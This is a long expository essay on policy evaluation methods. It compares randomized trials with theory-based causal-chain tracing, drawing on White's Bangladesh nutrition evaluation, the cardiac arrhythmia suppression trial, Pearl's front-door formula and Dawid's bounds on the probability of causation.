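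But redundancy is seldom complete. If the second outfielder would catch nine such balls in ten, Cortez adds one catch for every ten balls, though nobody could see this from a single play. The funder's question can also be ambiguous. Suppose two foundations would each pay for a project if the other did not. Each can truthfully say its own grant made no difference, yet if both withdrew for that reason, the project would not happen. A funder who asks what difference its grant made therefore has to specify the alternative, which might be that this grant disappears and others react, or that all the funding disappears.

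### One average from one setting

Defenders of mechanisms also criticize the experiments that critics compare their methods to. Much of this criticism followed the rise of trials in development economics. Picciotto recalls that in 2003 Esther Duflo, a co-founder of the Poverty Action Lab at MIT, said randomized evaluations could revolutionize social policy as they had revolutionized medicine. By 2011 the lab was managing 144 evaluations in 43 countries. Economists including Angus Deaton and Martin Ravallion disputed Duflo's claim. Picciotto himself objects that trials suit simple and stable programs, while most development programs are complex, change during implementation and operate in volatile surroundings.

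A more basic objection is that a successful trial has a narrow scope. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright accepts in *Are RCTs the gold standard?* (2007) that in an ideal trial the causal conclusion follows from a positive result. But that result holds for the population in the trial, and it applies to a different population only if that population meets strict conditions.

Some invented figures for the training course show why. Suppose it raises employment by 12 points among people who can reach the factories by bus and by nothing among people who cannot. In the district that ran the trial, half the applicants live on a bus route. In the next district only a tenth do. The average effects are:

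trial district: 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 0 = 6

next district: 0.1 × 12 + 0.9 × 0 = 1.2

An official who knows only the 6-point effect will expect five times too much from the course in the next district. If she also knows that the course works by preparing people for factory jobs, she will ask about the buses there. Evidence about production therefore helps even someone who cares only about difference-making to judge where else the course would make a difference.

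Scriven also questions what trials measure. In a good drug trial, neither patients nor doctors know who is receiving the drug, but in a trial of a training course everyone knows who is taking the course. Some of the gain may therefore come from being part of an experiment, and it may disappear when the course becomes routine. Like Cook, he also points to dropouts and to control groups that adopt the program. Scriven concludes that randomized trials of social programs have no general advantage over the best alternatives, and that funders should match the design to the problem.

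These are good reasons to read a trial carefully, but they don't show that an evaluator can do without a comparison group. A study of the participants alone also covers one setting, and its participants know they are in a program too. An evaluator who follows the trainees onto the bus and into the factory still does not know the 12-point effect, so she has no estimate to apply to the next district. Leaving out the comparison group can also cause a larger error. If a few members of the control group take the course anyway, a trial might estimate an effect of 5 points when the truth is 6. In the earlier example, an evaluator who looked only at the trainees before and after the course would have reported 60.

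*Are RCTs the gold standard?* does not give tracing a stronger status either. Cartwright lists several other methods from which a causal conclusion follows deductively if their assumptions hold. She considers testing a theory's predictions useful but does not include it in that group because, as Cook pointed out, several theories can fit the same data.

### What British official guidance accepts

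The UK Government's *Magenta Book* (2026), its guidance for departments on evaluating policy, includes both kinds of method. The government's Evaluation Task Force led the latest revision with volunteers from across government, according to the Civil Service's *Major shift in government evaluation as Magenta Book is updated* (2026). A short official summary from the UK Government (2026) lists six areas of substantive change since the 2020 edition, including value for money and artificial intelligence but not theory-based methods.

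The UK Government recommends theory-based methods when a program is complicated or adapts as it goes, when nobody can predict the outcomes at the outset, or when evaluators cannot construct a suitable counterfactual. It has used them to evaluate the UK Shared Prosperity Fund, which invests in local areas. Because governments choose places for their particular strengths or weaknesses, evaluators may find no area similar enough for comparison.

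The government thinks an evaluator can confirm that a program had an effect in the desired direction if she has a coherent theory, evidence specific enough to test it, and several sources that she can check against one another. She must also rule out alternative causes and expose her work to outside criticism. A note on the main theory-based methods reads: "These all allow attribution of causality, but none give precise estimates of effect sizes." When officials need to know how large a change a program caused, the government favors randomized trials or other designs with a comparison. Its flowchart recommends theory-based methods if none of those fits.

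In this guidance, the government describes contribution analysis as yielding a line of reasoning rather than definitive proof, which is hard to reconcile with its statement that theory-based methods explore whether a program "definitively contributed". The promise about direction is stronger than it may appear, because saying that a program improved an outcome means that Y(1) was better than Y(0). For the welder with the helpful cousin, that would be false even though every step from the course to the shipyard took place. To support such a claim, an evaluator must rule out causes that would have taken over without the program, as well as causes that were already at work.

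The government's guidance accepts that evaluators can credit a project with a change they observe directly, without a comparison group, but only where they are confident that nothing else would have changed. In its example, taken from Howard White, engineers bring water to a village and its people then spend less time fetching it.

It also considers funds that invite competing proposals to find promising new ideas. Projects in such a fund may pursue different outcomes by different means, which makes them hard to compare. Even so, the government says an estimate of each project's net impact will typically be desirable.

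## White's principles and what they concede

Howard White thinks evaluators should both test a program's theory and compare its participants with people outside it. He led evaluations at the World Bank and later directed the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie), which funds evaluations of development programs. *Theory-Based Impact Evaluation* (White, 2009) combines Weiss's interest in the causal chain with Cook's insistence on a counterfactual.

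### Six principles

White observes that evaluators widely endorse the theory-based approach but seldom carry it out well. He sets out six principles for doing so:

1. Map out the causal chain. The evaluator starts from the project documents, then asks managers, field staff and beneficiaries how they think the program works, and reads earlier studies. She revises the theory if staff redesign the program or the data surprise her.
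2. Understand the context. In Ghana, school repairs and new textbooks improved learning partly because the schools had been in such a poor state. The same spending might achieve little where schools already work well.
3. Anticipate heterogeneity, meaning that the effect will differ between groups. The evaluator should name the groups before she collects data. If she tests twenty arbitrary groups at the 5 percent significance level, she can expect about one apparent effect by chance alone.
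4. Evaluate impact rigorously, "using a credible counterfactual". This usually means finding a comparison group in a way that avoids selection bias, either by random assignment or by a statistical substitute for it.
5. Analyze the facts rigorously. The evaluator checks who received the program, whether they learned what it taught, and whether they acted on it.
6. Mix methods. Researchers who work with statistics should also read the anthropology of the area and spend time in the field, including in places the program does not reach.

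In his fourth principle, White accepts Cook's main objection. He defends using program theory alongside a comparison, so an evaluator who has only a confirmed causal chain cannot cite his principles for support.

White makes two further concessions to people who run trials without studying mechanisms. He wants evaluators to look beyond the average effect, but he considers it very likely to be the main figure of interest because cost-effectiveness calculations depend on it. He also accepts that some mechanisms cannot be separated. World Bank researchers found that rural electrification reduces the number of children women have. Television seemed to be one reason, because it spread knowledge of contraception, but the researchers could not isolate the many other possible mechanisms, such as higher incomes. White thinks an estimate of the overall effect may be the best evaluators can offer in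 such a case.

### A nutrition project in Bangladesh

White's main example is the Bangladesh Integrated Nutrition Project, which the government ran with World Bank support from 1995 to 2002. In the early 1990s about two-thirds of the country's children under five were underweight. The project recruited local women to weigh children under two every month, advise mothers on nutrition, and give extra food to malnourished children and pregnant women.

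Its designers believed that harmful habits caused at least as much malnutrition as poverty did. They pointed out that even children in the richest fifth of families were malnourished, and that many women ate less during pregnancy. They therefore expected most of the benefit to come from the advice. They took this model from a project in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu that had a reputation for success.

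Others doubted the theory from the start. According to the World Bank's *Project Performance Assessment Report Bangladesh Integrated Nutrition Project* (2005), the Bank's 1985 study of Bangladesh had called malnutrition essentially a problem of poverty and rural employment. British aid officials questioned whether the approach was right. The government agreed to the project only after the Bank scaled it down and made its expansion depend on a midterm review.

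Once the work began, the project's monitoring data showed high attendance and a large fall in severe malnutrition. The Bank decided in mid-1998, after a visit by its president, to follow the pilot with a national program. Nobody had yet evaluated the pilot thoroughly, and the final draft of the midterm evaluation did not appear until March 1999.

The charity Save the Children UK later compared project areas with other areas and found no difference in malnutrition. White then led a larger study for the World Bank's independent evaluation department, published as *Maintaining Momentum to 2015?* (2005). The project's evaluators had surveyed a comparison group, but it was too small, so White's team built a new one from a national nutrition survey. They used propensity score matching, which uses recorded traits to estimate how likely each child was to live in a project area. They then compared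 children inside and outside the project who had similar estimated likelihoods, though the two groups may still have differed in unrecorded ways.

The team measured each child's weight and height in standard deviations from the median of a reference population. At the midterm in 1998, the project had improved the average child's scores by just over 0.1 standard deviations. By the final survey in 2003, the effects were smaller and most were not statistically significant. The World Bank concluded that the project had reduced malnutrition by at most 5 percent, against targets of 25 percent for moderate malnutrition and 40 percent for severe malnutrition. White's later conclusion that "there was no project impact" overall slightly simplifies these results, and he adds that the most malnourished children did benefit.

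Results for pregnant women show how badly a simple before-and-after comparison could mislead. Women in the project areas gained enough weight in pregnancy to meet the project's target, but weight gain improved even more in the comparison areas. After adjusting for other influences, White's team estimated that the project added about 1 kilogram to weight gain per pregnancy, enough to raise birth weight by only about 20 grams. A direct estimate of the effect on birth weight was higher, at about 80 grams, and 270 grams if the mother was poorly nourished.

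Malnutrition was falling across the whole country. White attributes the trend to higher rice yields, rising incomes and cheaper rice. His evidence for this is weaker than his evidence about the project. The rice harvest fits the timing, but when his team analyzed national surveys, wealth, mothers' education, electricity and smaller families together accounted for only about a quarter of the fall in stunting. They proposed the harvest as a likely reason for some of the rest. Even if they were wrong, the comparison with other areas shows that malnutrition would have fallen without the project.

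### Where the chain broke

White's team also followed the project's theory step by step. The two World Bank reports contain these findings:

| Step in the theory | What the evaluators found |
| --- | --- |
| Mothers bring their children to be weighed | More than 90 percent of children came at least sometimes |
| Workers give food to the right children | 70 percent of eligible children did not receive it |
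| Mothers of those children also receive advice | More than a third said they had received none |
| Mothers learn from the advice | 63 percent said a baby should have the first breast milk, against 52 percent in comparison areas |
| Mothers act on what they know | 94 percent knew they should avoid hard work in pregnancy, but only 53 percent did so |
| The food adds to what the family already eats | 32 percent of women shared theirs, and many others ate no more than usual |

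So much food went to the wrong children partly because project workers misread growth charts. The evaluators showed workers four charts of imaginary children and asked how each child was doing. None of the ten workers described in the World Bank's project assessment recognized the healthy child. According to the Bank's larger study, ten workers in each subdistrict took the test, but they still understood the charts only modestly. The admission rules added to the problem by accepting children who were growing slowly even if they were well nourished. More than 40 percent of the children enrolled to receive food were not malnourished.

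The project also gave its advice to the wrong people, or at least to too few people. Only one in five women made decisions about her own and her children's health alone, and only one in ten did so among those who lived with a mother-in-law. Men did the shopping. White first learned of the mother-in-law's importance from an anthropologist's book. His team then used the survey's lists of household members to identify women who lived with their mothers-in-law, and found that in conservative areas these women were less likely to take part. Women in one focus group said they might follow the advice after their mothers-in-law had died.

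Without the comparison, White could not have known that the project's average effect was small, but the comparison didn't show how to improve the project. The broken steps in the theory suggested inviting husbands and mothers-in-law to the counseling, training the workers better, and concentrating the food on the most malnourished children. The explanations for why those steps failed are less secure than the estimate of the effect, because they rest partly on interviews and on regressions whose assumptions White admits many researchers reject.

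An evaluator who looked only at the steps would have had good reason to suspect the failure, because so many eligible children went unfed. But she would also have seen high attendance, better-informed mothers and a fall in malnutrition, all as predicted, and a supporter of the project could have called the steps that failed minor faults in a successful program. The Bank's operational staff rated the project's outcome satisfactory, while White's assessment rated it moderately unsatisfactory.

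His team also found that the project was expensive. By the final survey it cost $4,095 for each life saved through better nutrition. Using a simulation, they estimated that giving rice to families with children would have cost $2,223 per life.

The Bank continued with the national program anyway. In 2006 its nutrition team published a document that presented the pilot as an unqualified success. White reports that the national program closed early, after three years, and that its staff abandoned the planned impact study because they had implemented the program too weakly for it to have an effect. Their final report recommended reforms much like those his department had proposed two years earlier. Not everyone accepted his account of the pilot. Another review, *The Bangladesh Integrated Nutrition Project*, mentions considerable debate about the pilot's impact in the press and among scientists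 and donors.

### Factual and counterfactual analysis

White's fifth principle relies on a distinction between factual and counterfactual analysis. Factual analysis describes what happened, such as how many eligible children received food, while counterfactual analysis estimates what would have happened without the program. He thinks many links in a causal chain need only factual analysis.

An evaluation in Kenya shows how useful theory-based evaluation can be. World Bank evaluators found that an agricultural advice service had no effect on crop yields, and tracing how the advice reached farmers was enough to explain why. Scientists at the research stations were not passing on what they learned to the field workers, who were telling farmers to adopt practices that most farmers had adopted long ago.

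Factual analysis has its own standards. For example, researchers who sampled villages to compare those with and without a program may be unable to tell a government what share of its poorest citizens the program reaches, because their sample does not represent the whole population. They can estimate that share only if they can weight the sample to correct for this.

White also warns that some questions look factual but are not. Suppose a government gives a school $1,000 and receipts show that the head teacher spent it all on books. With invented figures, the school would otherwise have spent $800 of its own money on books, and it now uses that money to paint the classrooms. The grant's effect on spending on books is:

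$1,000 − $800 = $200

The receipts are accurate, but they don't show the $800. White suggests comparing the school's spending before and after the grant or, preferably, comparing schools with and without grants.

The same problem affects several links in the Bangladesh chain. In the project areas, 63 percent of mothers knew a baby should have the first breast milk, compared with 52 percent in the comparison areas. If the two groups of mothers were otherwise alike, the project raised the share by at most 11 percentage points. Without the comparison, an evaluator might have marked this step as a clear success.

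For children who received food, observation alone would have made the project look less effective than it was. Those under one year old improved their weight for age by 0.1 standard deviations. In the national survey, children of that age typically lost 0.5 over three months, so the World Bank estimated the effect of the food as:

0.1 − (−0.5) = 0.6

This estimate is rough, and White's team acknowledged trouble finding suitable comparison children. Workers gave food to many children because they had recently grown slowly, and some would have recovered anyway, so 0.6 may be too high. Even so, the calculation shows that evaluators may need a counterfactual for the intermediate steps as well as for the final outcome.

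### The critics' anti-theory

A program's staff are unlikely to supply the best arguments against it, so White recommends asking its critics for a theory too. He did this in a World Bank study of social funds, which pay for small projects, such as schools and clinics, that communities are supposed to choose. Fund managers argued that the funds strengthened government because officials learned from the funds' example and from helping to run them. Critics argued that the funds weakened government by hiring away its staff, bypassing its procedures and disrupting its ministries' plans. The evaluators tested both the official theory and this "anti-theory".

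An anti-theory gives the evaluator specific things to look for that the managers would not have suggested, such as officials leaving a ministry to join the fund. This is a good answer to the charge that theory-based evaluators look only for confirmation. An anti-theory also differs from the rival explanations in Scriven's procedure, because the critics agreed that the funds had an effect but thought it was harmful.

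An anti-theory therefore does not replace a comparison. If ministries were already losing staff to better-paid jobs elsewhere, both the managers and the critics could be wrong about the funds' effect. In Bangladesh, by contrast, the most useful opposing theory was in the Bank's 1985 study. An evaluator who had taken it seriously would have checked incomes and rice prices before crediting the project with the fall in malnutrition.

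White also found during fieldwork that people can use the terms of an official theory differently from how an outsider would understand them. In Zambia, everyone involved said that "the community" had chosen the local project, although a small committee had often made the choice. One official ended a phone call by saying "I have a community in my office".

### When there are too few cases

White's fourth principle is difficult to apply to a campaign to change one law. Three years after publishing it, he and Daniel Phillips, a colleague at 3ie, examined what evaluators can do when there are too few cases for a statistical comparison. White and Phillips call small-n methods the best available option in four situations:

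- Only one or a few cases exist.
- The cases differ so much that an average would be useless and each subgroup is too small to analyze. In one of the six Bangladeshi subdistricts surveyed, for instance, the project counseled couples instead of women alone. Nobody could separate the effect of counseling couples from other features of that place.
- The policy applies to the whole country at once.
- Politics or a lack of money prevents a comparison. Here, they advise evaluators to ask for more resources before giving up.

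White's principles rule out two common excuses for not using a comparison group. The first is that it would be unethical to leave anyone untreated, but evaluators can compare a new treatment with the usual one. They can also encourage a random selection of people to use a program that is open to everyone, and then compare people who did and did not receive the encouragement. The second is that a complex program automatically needs a small-n method, but a trial can show whether such a program works even if nobody fully understands how.

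White and Phillips then look for common ground among four methods: realist evaluation, general elimination, process tracing and contribution analysis. From these they derive a general procedure, in which evaluators may return to earlier steps as evidence comes in:

1. State which outcome changed and what causal question the evaluation must answer.
2. Write down the program's theory, including the assumptions and risks behind each link.
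3. Plan what evidence to collect, from whom, and how to analyze it.
4. Write down other possible explanations, and for each one, what evidence would be present if it were true and what would be present if it were false.
5. Test all the explanations against the evidence and reconstruct the causal chain that actually occurred.

They also recommend a careful chronology, since a cause cannot come after its effect. But people can react to an expected event before it happens, so the evaluator should find out who knew it was coming.

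One of their examples is Oxfam's evaluation of its "Fair Play for Africa" campaign, which aimed to get African civil society groups to work together on health care. The evaluators asked whether any improvement in cooperation came from Oxfam's campaign, from other groups' efforts, or from both. They concluded that the campaign had improved cooperation, but that others had already done significant work in some countries. In Malawi, for example, an earlier campaign on medicine supplies had brought such groups together. An evaluator who looked only at the groups' cooperation during Oxfam's campaign could have given Oxfam too much credit.

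### Implicit counterfactuals

White and Phillips argue that explanations of this kind "include implicit counterfactuals". They mean that a good evaluator finds evidence for one explanation and plausibly shows that the others lack such evidence. Ruling out the other explanations shows that the outcome would not have occurred without the program only if no other cause, like the welder's cousin, would have produced it instead.

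The argument also has a problem when more than one explanation survives. Suppose an evaluator had applied the procedure to the Bangladesh project using only evidence from the project areas. She would have found that the project was active and that rice had become cheaper, so she would probably have kept both explanations. White and Phillips think she should then be able to judge the project's contribution, at least on a scale from no discernible impact to high impact. The broken steps might have led her toward the low end, but White's team found how low the impact was only by looking at children outside the project.

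White and Phillips adopt Scriven's phrase "beyond reasonable doubt", borrowed from criminal law, as their standard of proof. The evidence should be strong enough to convince a reasonable and independent person. Elsewhere they accept a "plausible association" as the goal of contribution analysis, which is a much weaker standard. A defendant may plausibly have committed a crime even though the evidence falls far short of what a conviction requires. An evaluator who follows their advice therefore needs to say which standard she has met.

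This is compatible with White's fourth principle in a narrow sense. GSDRC's summary of *Some Reflections on Current Debates in Impact Evaluation* (2009) shows that White already thought an evaluator could sometimes have a counterfactual without a comparison group. He wanted researchers to use experiments or close substitutes wherever they could, and warned that other approaches would not usually give precise figures. White and Phillips likewise reserve small-n methods for cases where a statistical comparison is impossible or of no use.

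However, the fourth principle requires the counterfactual to be credible, and readers cannot judge a counterfactual that the evaluator leaves implicit. When White constructed counterfactual national accounts to study foreign aid, others could inspect his assumptions. A small-n evaluator can meet the same standard by stating what she thinks would have happened without the program and giving her evidence. White and Phillips come close to requiring this when they ask for rival hypotheses in the form of "carefully constructed counterfactuals". But they say only that evaluators "usually" state rival hypotheses when they summarize what the methods have in common.

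In their paper, White and Phillips conclude that these methods can establish what a program caused if evaluators apply them properly and guard against the biases that lead people to overestimate a program's influence. White was less confident in *Can we do small n impact evaluations?*, a guest post on a World Bank blog. He recalls that he kept asking what counts as credible causal evidence and found "no explicit answer to this question" in the methods he and Phillips had reviewed. At best, the methods' proponents advised evaluators to use mixed methods, which he considered little more informative than a promise to use methods. White's own sixth principle also calls for mixed methods, but alongside a credible counterfactual.

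White also thought experts agreed less about small-n studies than about statistical comparisons. 3ie had asked more than 200 reviewers to assess over 1,300 proposals for statistical comparisons, and the reviewers largely agreed on what they wanted to see. He doubted that ten evaluators in a room would agree on what makes a good small-n design. He called for stronger methods and agreement on them, so that evaluators could judge small-n programs with confidence. At the time of his post, 3ie funded only studies built around an experiment or a close statistical substitute.

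## What a confirmed causal chain proves

In Bangladesh, White's team found that several steps in the nutrition project's theory did not hold. In another program, an evaluator may find that every step held: staff ran the program, people took part, they learned what it taught and acted on it, and the outcome improved. Mayne thinks the evaluator can then often claim that the program contributed to the improvement, while Cook thinks the evaluator still does not know whether it made any difference.

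### Missing steps and intact steps

It is easier to show that a program did not cause an outcome than that it did. If a doctor prescribes a medicine for Ann and she recovers without taking it, we know without a comparison group that the medicine did not cure her. *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (Dawid, Humphreys and Musio, 2019) proves a general rule for chains in which each step influences the outcome only through the next one. In such a chain, the program affects the outcome if and only if every step affects the step after it, so one failed step is enough to show that the program did not affect the outcome.

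The refutation fails if the program had another path to the outcome. Ann may have recovered because seeing the doctor reassured her. This is why Weiss told evaluators to follow several paths at once.

A step's failure can also cause the outcome by itself. A welding course might be so dull that a trainee learns nothing, gives up the trade and takes an office job she would have refused if she had become a welder. The course would then have caused her to get a job without teaching her to weld. Dawid and colleagues allow for such cases. When a step is missing, the chain no longer supports the causal claim, so the lowest possible probability that the program caused the outcome drops to zero. The highest possible probability also drops to zero if the step's absence could not have led to the outcome.

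When a step fails for only some participants, the failure limits how large the effect can be. Since 70 percent of eligible children in Bangladesh received no food, the food could have directly helped at most 30 percent of them.

Intact steps are much weaker evidence, because each link in the chain is itself a causal claim. Consider the training course again, where 60 in 100 trainees have a job after a year and 54 would have had one anyway. Suppose 80 in 100 trainees know a trade at the end of the course, but 20 of them would have known it without the course. Suppose also that knowing the trade raises a trainee's chance of a job from 52 to 62 percent. If the course works only by teaching the trade, its effect is the product of the effects of the two links:

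(0.80 − 0.20) × (0.62 − 0.52) = 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06

An evaluator who follows only the trainees correctly sees that most learned a trade and most found work, but the program raised their employment rate by only 6 percentage points. To learn the program's effect, she would have to know how many trainees would have had a trade anyway and how many of those with a trade would have found work without one.

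Long chains are also weak because the effects of their links multiply. If a program theory has five links and each step raises the probability of the next by 80 percentage points, the program raises the probability of the final outcome by only 33 points.

An evaluator can assume a link like the one in Mayne's vaccination example only because someone else has already compared vaccinated people with unvaccinated ones. For most links in a social program, nobody has made such a comparison.

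### The arrhythmia trial

In the 1980s, cardiologists had a well-developed theory of how to prevent sudden death in patients who had survived a heart attack. Many of these patients have extra heartbeats, in which the left ventricle contracts before it has filled with blood. Extra beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic and quickly fatal quivering of the heart. Cardiologists therefore expected drugs that suppress the extra beats to prevent sudden deaths.

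The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial began in 1987 to test this theory. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, it enrolled patients who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and who had at least six extra beats an hour. The investigators first gave them one of three drugs (encainide, flecainide or moricizine) and recorded their heartbeat. By the end of March 1989, 2,309 patients had entered this stage, and the drugs had suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them. The investigators randomized only those 1,727 to an active drug or a placebo, so every patient in the comparison had already responded to a drug as the theory required.

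The investigators stopped using encainide and flecainide in 1989, because 56 of the 730 patients taking them had died, against 22 of the 725 taking a placebo. The final results for the two drugs appeared in 1991, after an average follow-up of ten months. Journal Watch, a digest of medical research, gives the same totals as the last row of this table:

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
| --- | --- | --- |
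| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart conditions | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 | 26 |

An evaluator who followed only the patients on the drugs would have found 692 of the 755 alive, or 92 percent. In each survivor, a drug had suppressed the extra beats and the patient had lived, as the theory predicted. She could have documented hundreds of complete causal chains without learning that 96.5 percent of similar patients survived on a placebo. If the drugs saved nobody, they killed about 37 of the 63 patients who died while taking them.

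*Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* recounts that safety data from 1980 and 1985 had already linked flecainide to new disturbances of the heartbeat, particularly in patients with heart disease. An evaluator who followed White's advice to look for an anti-theory could have found one there. She would then have had plausible mechanisms for both preventing and causing deaths, and no way of telling which was stronger. Even after the trial, the investigators reported that they did not know how the drugs had caused the extra deaths. They then tested the third drug against a placebo and ended that study early too, because more patients on the drug died.

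*How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* contrasts two interpretations of the case. On the usual one, which the paper takes from Jeremy Howick, the trial shows that statistical evidence is better than evidence about mechanisms. Bennett Holman instead blames the drug industry's influence and concludes that the case does not justify this ranking. He may be right about why so many doctors trusted the drugs. But even honest and thorough evidence about treated patients alone would not have revealed the harm, because the drugs raised the death rate by less than 5 percentage points in patients who were already at high risk.

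People who paid too little attention to mechanisms have also misread the trial. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors extended the trial's result to many other heart conditions without direct evidence. As Cartwright's argument about trials implies, the comparison with placebo showed that the drugs were dangerous for the patients in the trial, but it didn't show which other patients they would endanger.

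### Pearl's front-door formula

In 1995 the computer scientist Judea Pearl published a mathematical result that seems to support defenders of mechanisms. He showed that researchers can estimate a program's effect by measuring the step through which it works, even if hidden traits influence both who takes part and how they fare. Statisticians call this the front-door criterion. The usual method, the back-door criterion, adjusts for the traits themselves.

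The formula estimates Y(0), the outcome that participants would have had without the program. Let *m* stand for the possible results of the intermediate step. In the version for people who took part, the formula is:

estimated Y(0) = Σ P(*m* | no program) × E[Y | program, *m*]

P(*m* | no program) is the share of non-participants with result *m*, and E[Y | program, *m*] is the average outcome of participants with that result. The sum is over all possible results.

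In the training example, the intermediate step has only two results, since a person either knows the trade or does not. Suppose a survey finds that 20 in 100 young people who never applied know the trade. Among the trainees, 62 percent of those who learned it have a job, against 52 percent of those who did not. The formula gives:

(0.20 × 62) + (0.80 × 52) = 12.4 + 41.6 = 54

This is the right answer, and subtracting it from 60 gives the true effect of 6 points. The front-door calculation avoids the selection bias that produced the earlier estimate of 20 points because the only figure it takes from the non-applicants is the share who know the trade, not their employment rate.

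The calculation gives the right answer only if the course affects employment solely by teaching the trade. If the certificate also impresses employers, the formula leaves out that part of the effect. There must also be no unmeasured trait that influences both who learns the trade and who finds work, or both who enrolls and who learns the trade. Keen trainees probably study harder and also search harder for jobs, in which case the 10-point gap between 62 and 52 is partly due to selection. Researchers have seldom used the formula because they doubt that these conditions often hold.

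The arrhythmia drugs show how badly the first condition can fail. The drugs must have killed patients through some effect other than suppressing the extra heartbeats, unless the suppression was itself deadly. An evaluator who measured only the extra beats would have left that other effect out of her calculation.

The formula also requires data on people outside the program, to show how often the step occurs without it, and on participants for whom the step did not occur. Because it compares participants with one another, it gives no estimate when the chain holds for every participant or when only a single case is studied. If all 100 trainees had learned the trade, for example, there would be nobody from whom to calculate the 52 percent.

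### A check against a job-training experiment

One of these requirements no longer applies when people cannot get the service without signing up for the program. The evaluator then knows without a survey that the step never occurs among non-participants. *Front-Door Versus Back-Door Adjustment With Unmeasured Confounding* (Glynn and Kashin, 2018) shows that in this situation the front-door estimate does not depend on a control group. It suggests that this could help researchers when withholding a program from anyone would be unethical.

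Glynn and Kashin illustrated the method with the National Job Training Partnership Act Study, an evaluation of American job training. The study includes both a randomized experiment and a separate group of people who did not take part, so researchers can calculate an effect without using the experiment and then compare it with the experimental result. Some people signed up for the program but dropped out before receiving any service. They therefore treated signing up as the program and receiving the service as the intermediate step, and measured earnings over 18 months.

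In their method, people who signed up but received nothing stand in for a control group. Suppose, with invented figures, that 75 in 100 people who sign up attend the course. A year later, 64 percent of those who attended have a job, against 48 percent of those who did not. The front-door estimate of the effect of signing up is:

0.75 × (64 − 48) = 12

But those who attended were probably keener or better organized. If 56 percent of them would have found work without the course, the true effect is:

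0.75 × (64 − 56) = 6

The method doubled the estimated effect. Glynn and Kashin concluded that it was a useful alternative to ordinary adjustment even when its assumptions fail, but they expected it to overstate the program's benefit for adult men.

*Front-door Difference-in-Differences Estimators*, a companion paper by Glynn and Kashin, tries to remove this error by also comparing the two groups before the program. In the invented example, suppose the future attenders were already 8 points more likely to have a job than the future dropouts two years earlier. Subtracting this difference gives an estimate of 0.75 × (16 − 8) = 6 points. The correction works if the difference between the groups would have stayed the same without the program. If researchers think one estimate is too high and the other too low, they can report both as limits on the true effect.

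Glynn and Kashin report that these techniques can recover the result of the experiment using data only on people who signed up, which is a real success for the study of mechanisms. But this is one evaluation, and Glynn and Kashin had an experimental result to compare theirs with. The method also still requires the kind of comparison that defenders of tracing hoped to avoid, between people who signed up and received training and people who signed up but did not receive it.

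The same job-training study shows how much estimates made without randomization depend on the quality of data about untreated people. According to Glynn and Kashin, James Heckman and colleagues found in 1998 that ordinary matching came close to the experimental result only when researchers had detailed information on past jobs and earnings. *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins* (2026) compares estimates from non-randomized data with the results of 37 randomized trials of job training and finds them similar. An evaluator who cannot assign places by lottery may therefore learn more from good records on similar people outside the program than from another round of interviews with participants.

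### Whether treatment caused one success

All of these methods estimate an average over many people. An evaluator of a single lobbying campaign or grant wants to know whether it caused a particular outcome. Even a perfect trial of many similar cases can only narrow the probability that it did to a range, which for the training course was 10 to 77 percent.

Imagine a trial so large that chance plays no part in its results. The outcome occurs in 30 percent of treated cases and 12 percent of untreated cases. Of every 100 treated cases, 30 therefore succeed, and 12 would have succeeded without treatment. If those 12 are all among the 30, the treatment made the difference for the other 18:

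18 ÷ 30 = 60 percent

If the treatment instead prevented all 12 from succeeding and produced 30 successes among the rest, it caused all 30. The probability that it caused any one treated success could therefore be anywhere from 60 to 100 percent.

Process tracers hope to narrow the range by looking at the steps in between. Dawid and colleagues calculated how far they can do so under very favorable conditions. Experiments have already established the strength of every link, the chain is the only route to the outcome, and no hidden factor influences more than one step. In the case at hand, the investigator checks every step and finds that it occurred. The following table applies their formulas to three comparisons, of which Ann's medicine is their own example:

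| What the investigator knows | 30% treated, 12% untreated | Ann's medicine: 67% and 33% | Training course: 60% and 54% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the trial's results | 60 to 100% | 50 to 100% | 10 to 77% |
| Every step occurred in an endless chain of equally strong links | 78 to 100% | 58 to 100% | 20 to 66% |
| Every step occurred in the most informative chain possible | 88% | 67% | 46% |

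The middle row shows that even the closest examination of a causal chain may not establish the cause. If the investigator checks infinitely many steps in the training course's causal chain and finds them all intact, the probability that the course got this trainee her job can still be narrowed only to between 20 and 66 percent.

A few well-placed facts can do better than an endless series of similar ones. The most informative chain has a single step, which nobody can reach without the treatment and which always leads to the outcome. Take 1,000 treated cases in the first comparison. About 205 reach the step and succeed. Of the remaining 795, about 95 succeed anyway, which makes 300 successes in all. Among the 205, about 25 would have succeeded without treatment, because 12 percent of untreated cases do. The treatment therefore made the difference for the other 180:

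180 ÷ 205 = 88 percent

For the 95 who succeeded without reaching the step, the probability that the treatment caused their success is zero. Tracing has separated the successes that the treatment probably caused from those it certainly did not. It has not changed the total number caused by the treatment, which is still 180 out of 300, or 60 percent, because that number comes from the comparison with untreated cases.

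Some steps in a causal chain are hardly worth checking because they were very likely to happen anyway. Dawid and colleagues imagine a row of 121 dominoes in which the fall of each one raises the next one's chance of falling from 0.5 to 99.5 percent. Someone knocked over the first domino, and the last one is down. The probability that the first caused the last to fall is at least 46.1 percent. If an investigator learns that the second domino fell, this minimum rises only to 46.3 percent, since she already expected it to fall. If she learns that the middle one fell, the minimum rises to 50.1 percent. Similarly, an evaluator learns little by confirming that people attended a course they had signed up for. She would learn more by checking a step in the middle, where the chain was more likely to have failed.

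All these figures depend on assumptions that evaluators can rarely defend. Murtas, Dawid and Musio (2017), in *New bounds for the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis*, acknowledge that it is not always reasonable to assume that a chain is the only route. If there are other routes, the upper limit calculated with the known steps may be higher or lower than the one calculated without them, so they suggest calculating both and using the smaller. Most program theories also lack an experiment on each link.

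The results are a problem for both sides of the dispute. Experimentalists cannot claim that a trial, however good, settles what happened in one case. Tracing can raise the minimum probability that the treatment caused the success from 60 to 88 percent, or prove that the treatment was irrelevant, and a trial alone can do neither. But defenders of tracing need the 12 percent success rate among untreated cases to calculate any of these figures. If they know only that 30 percent of treated cases succeed, the untreated rate might be just as high, and the minimum falls to zero.

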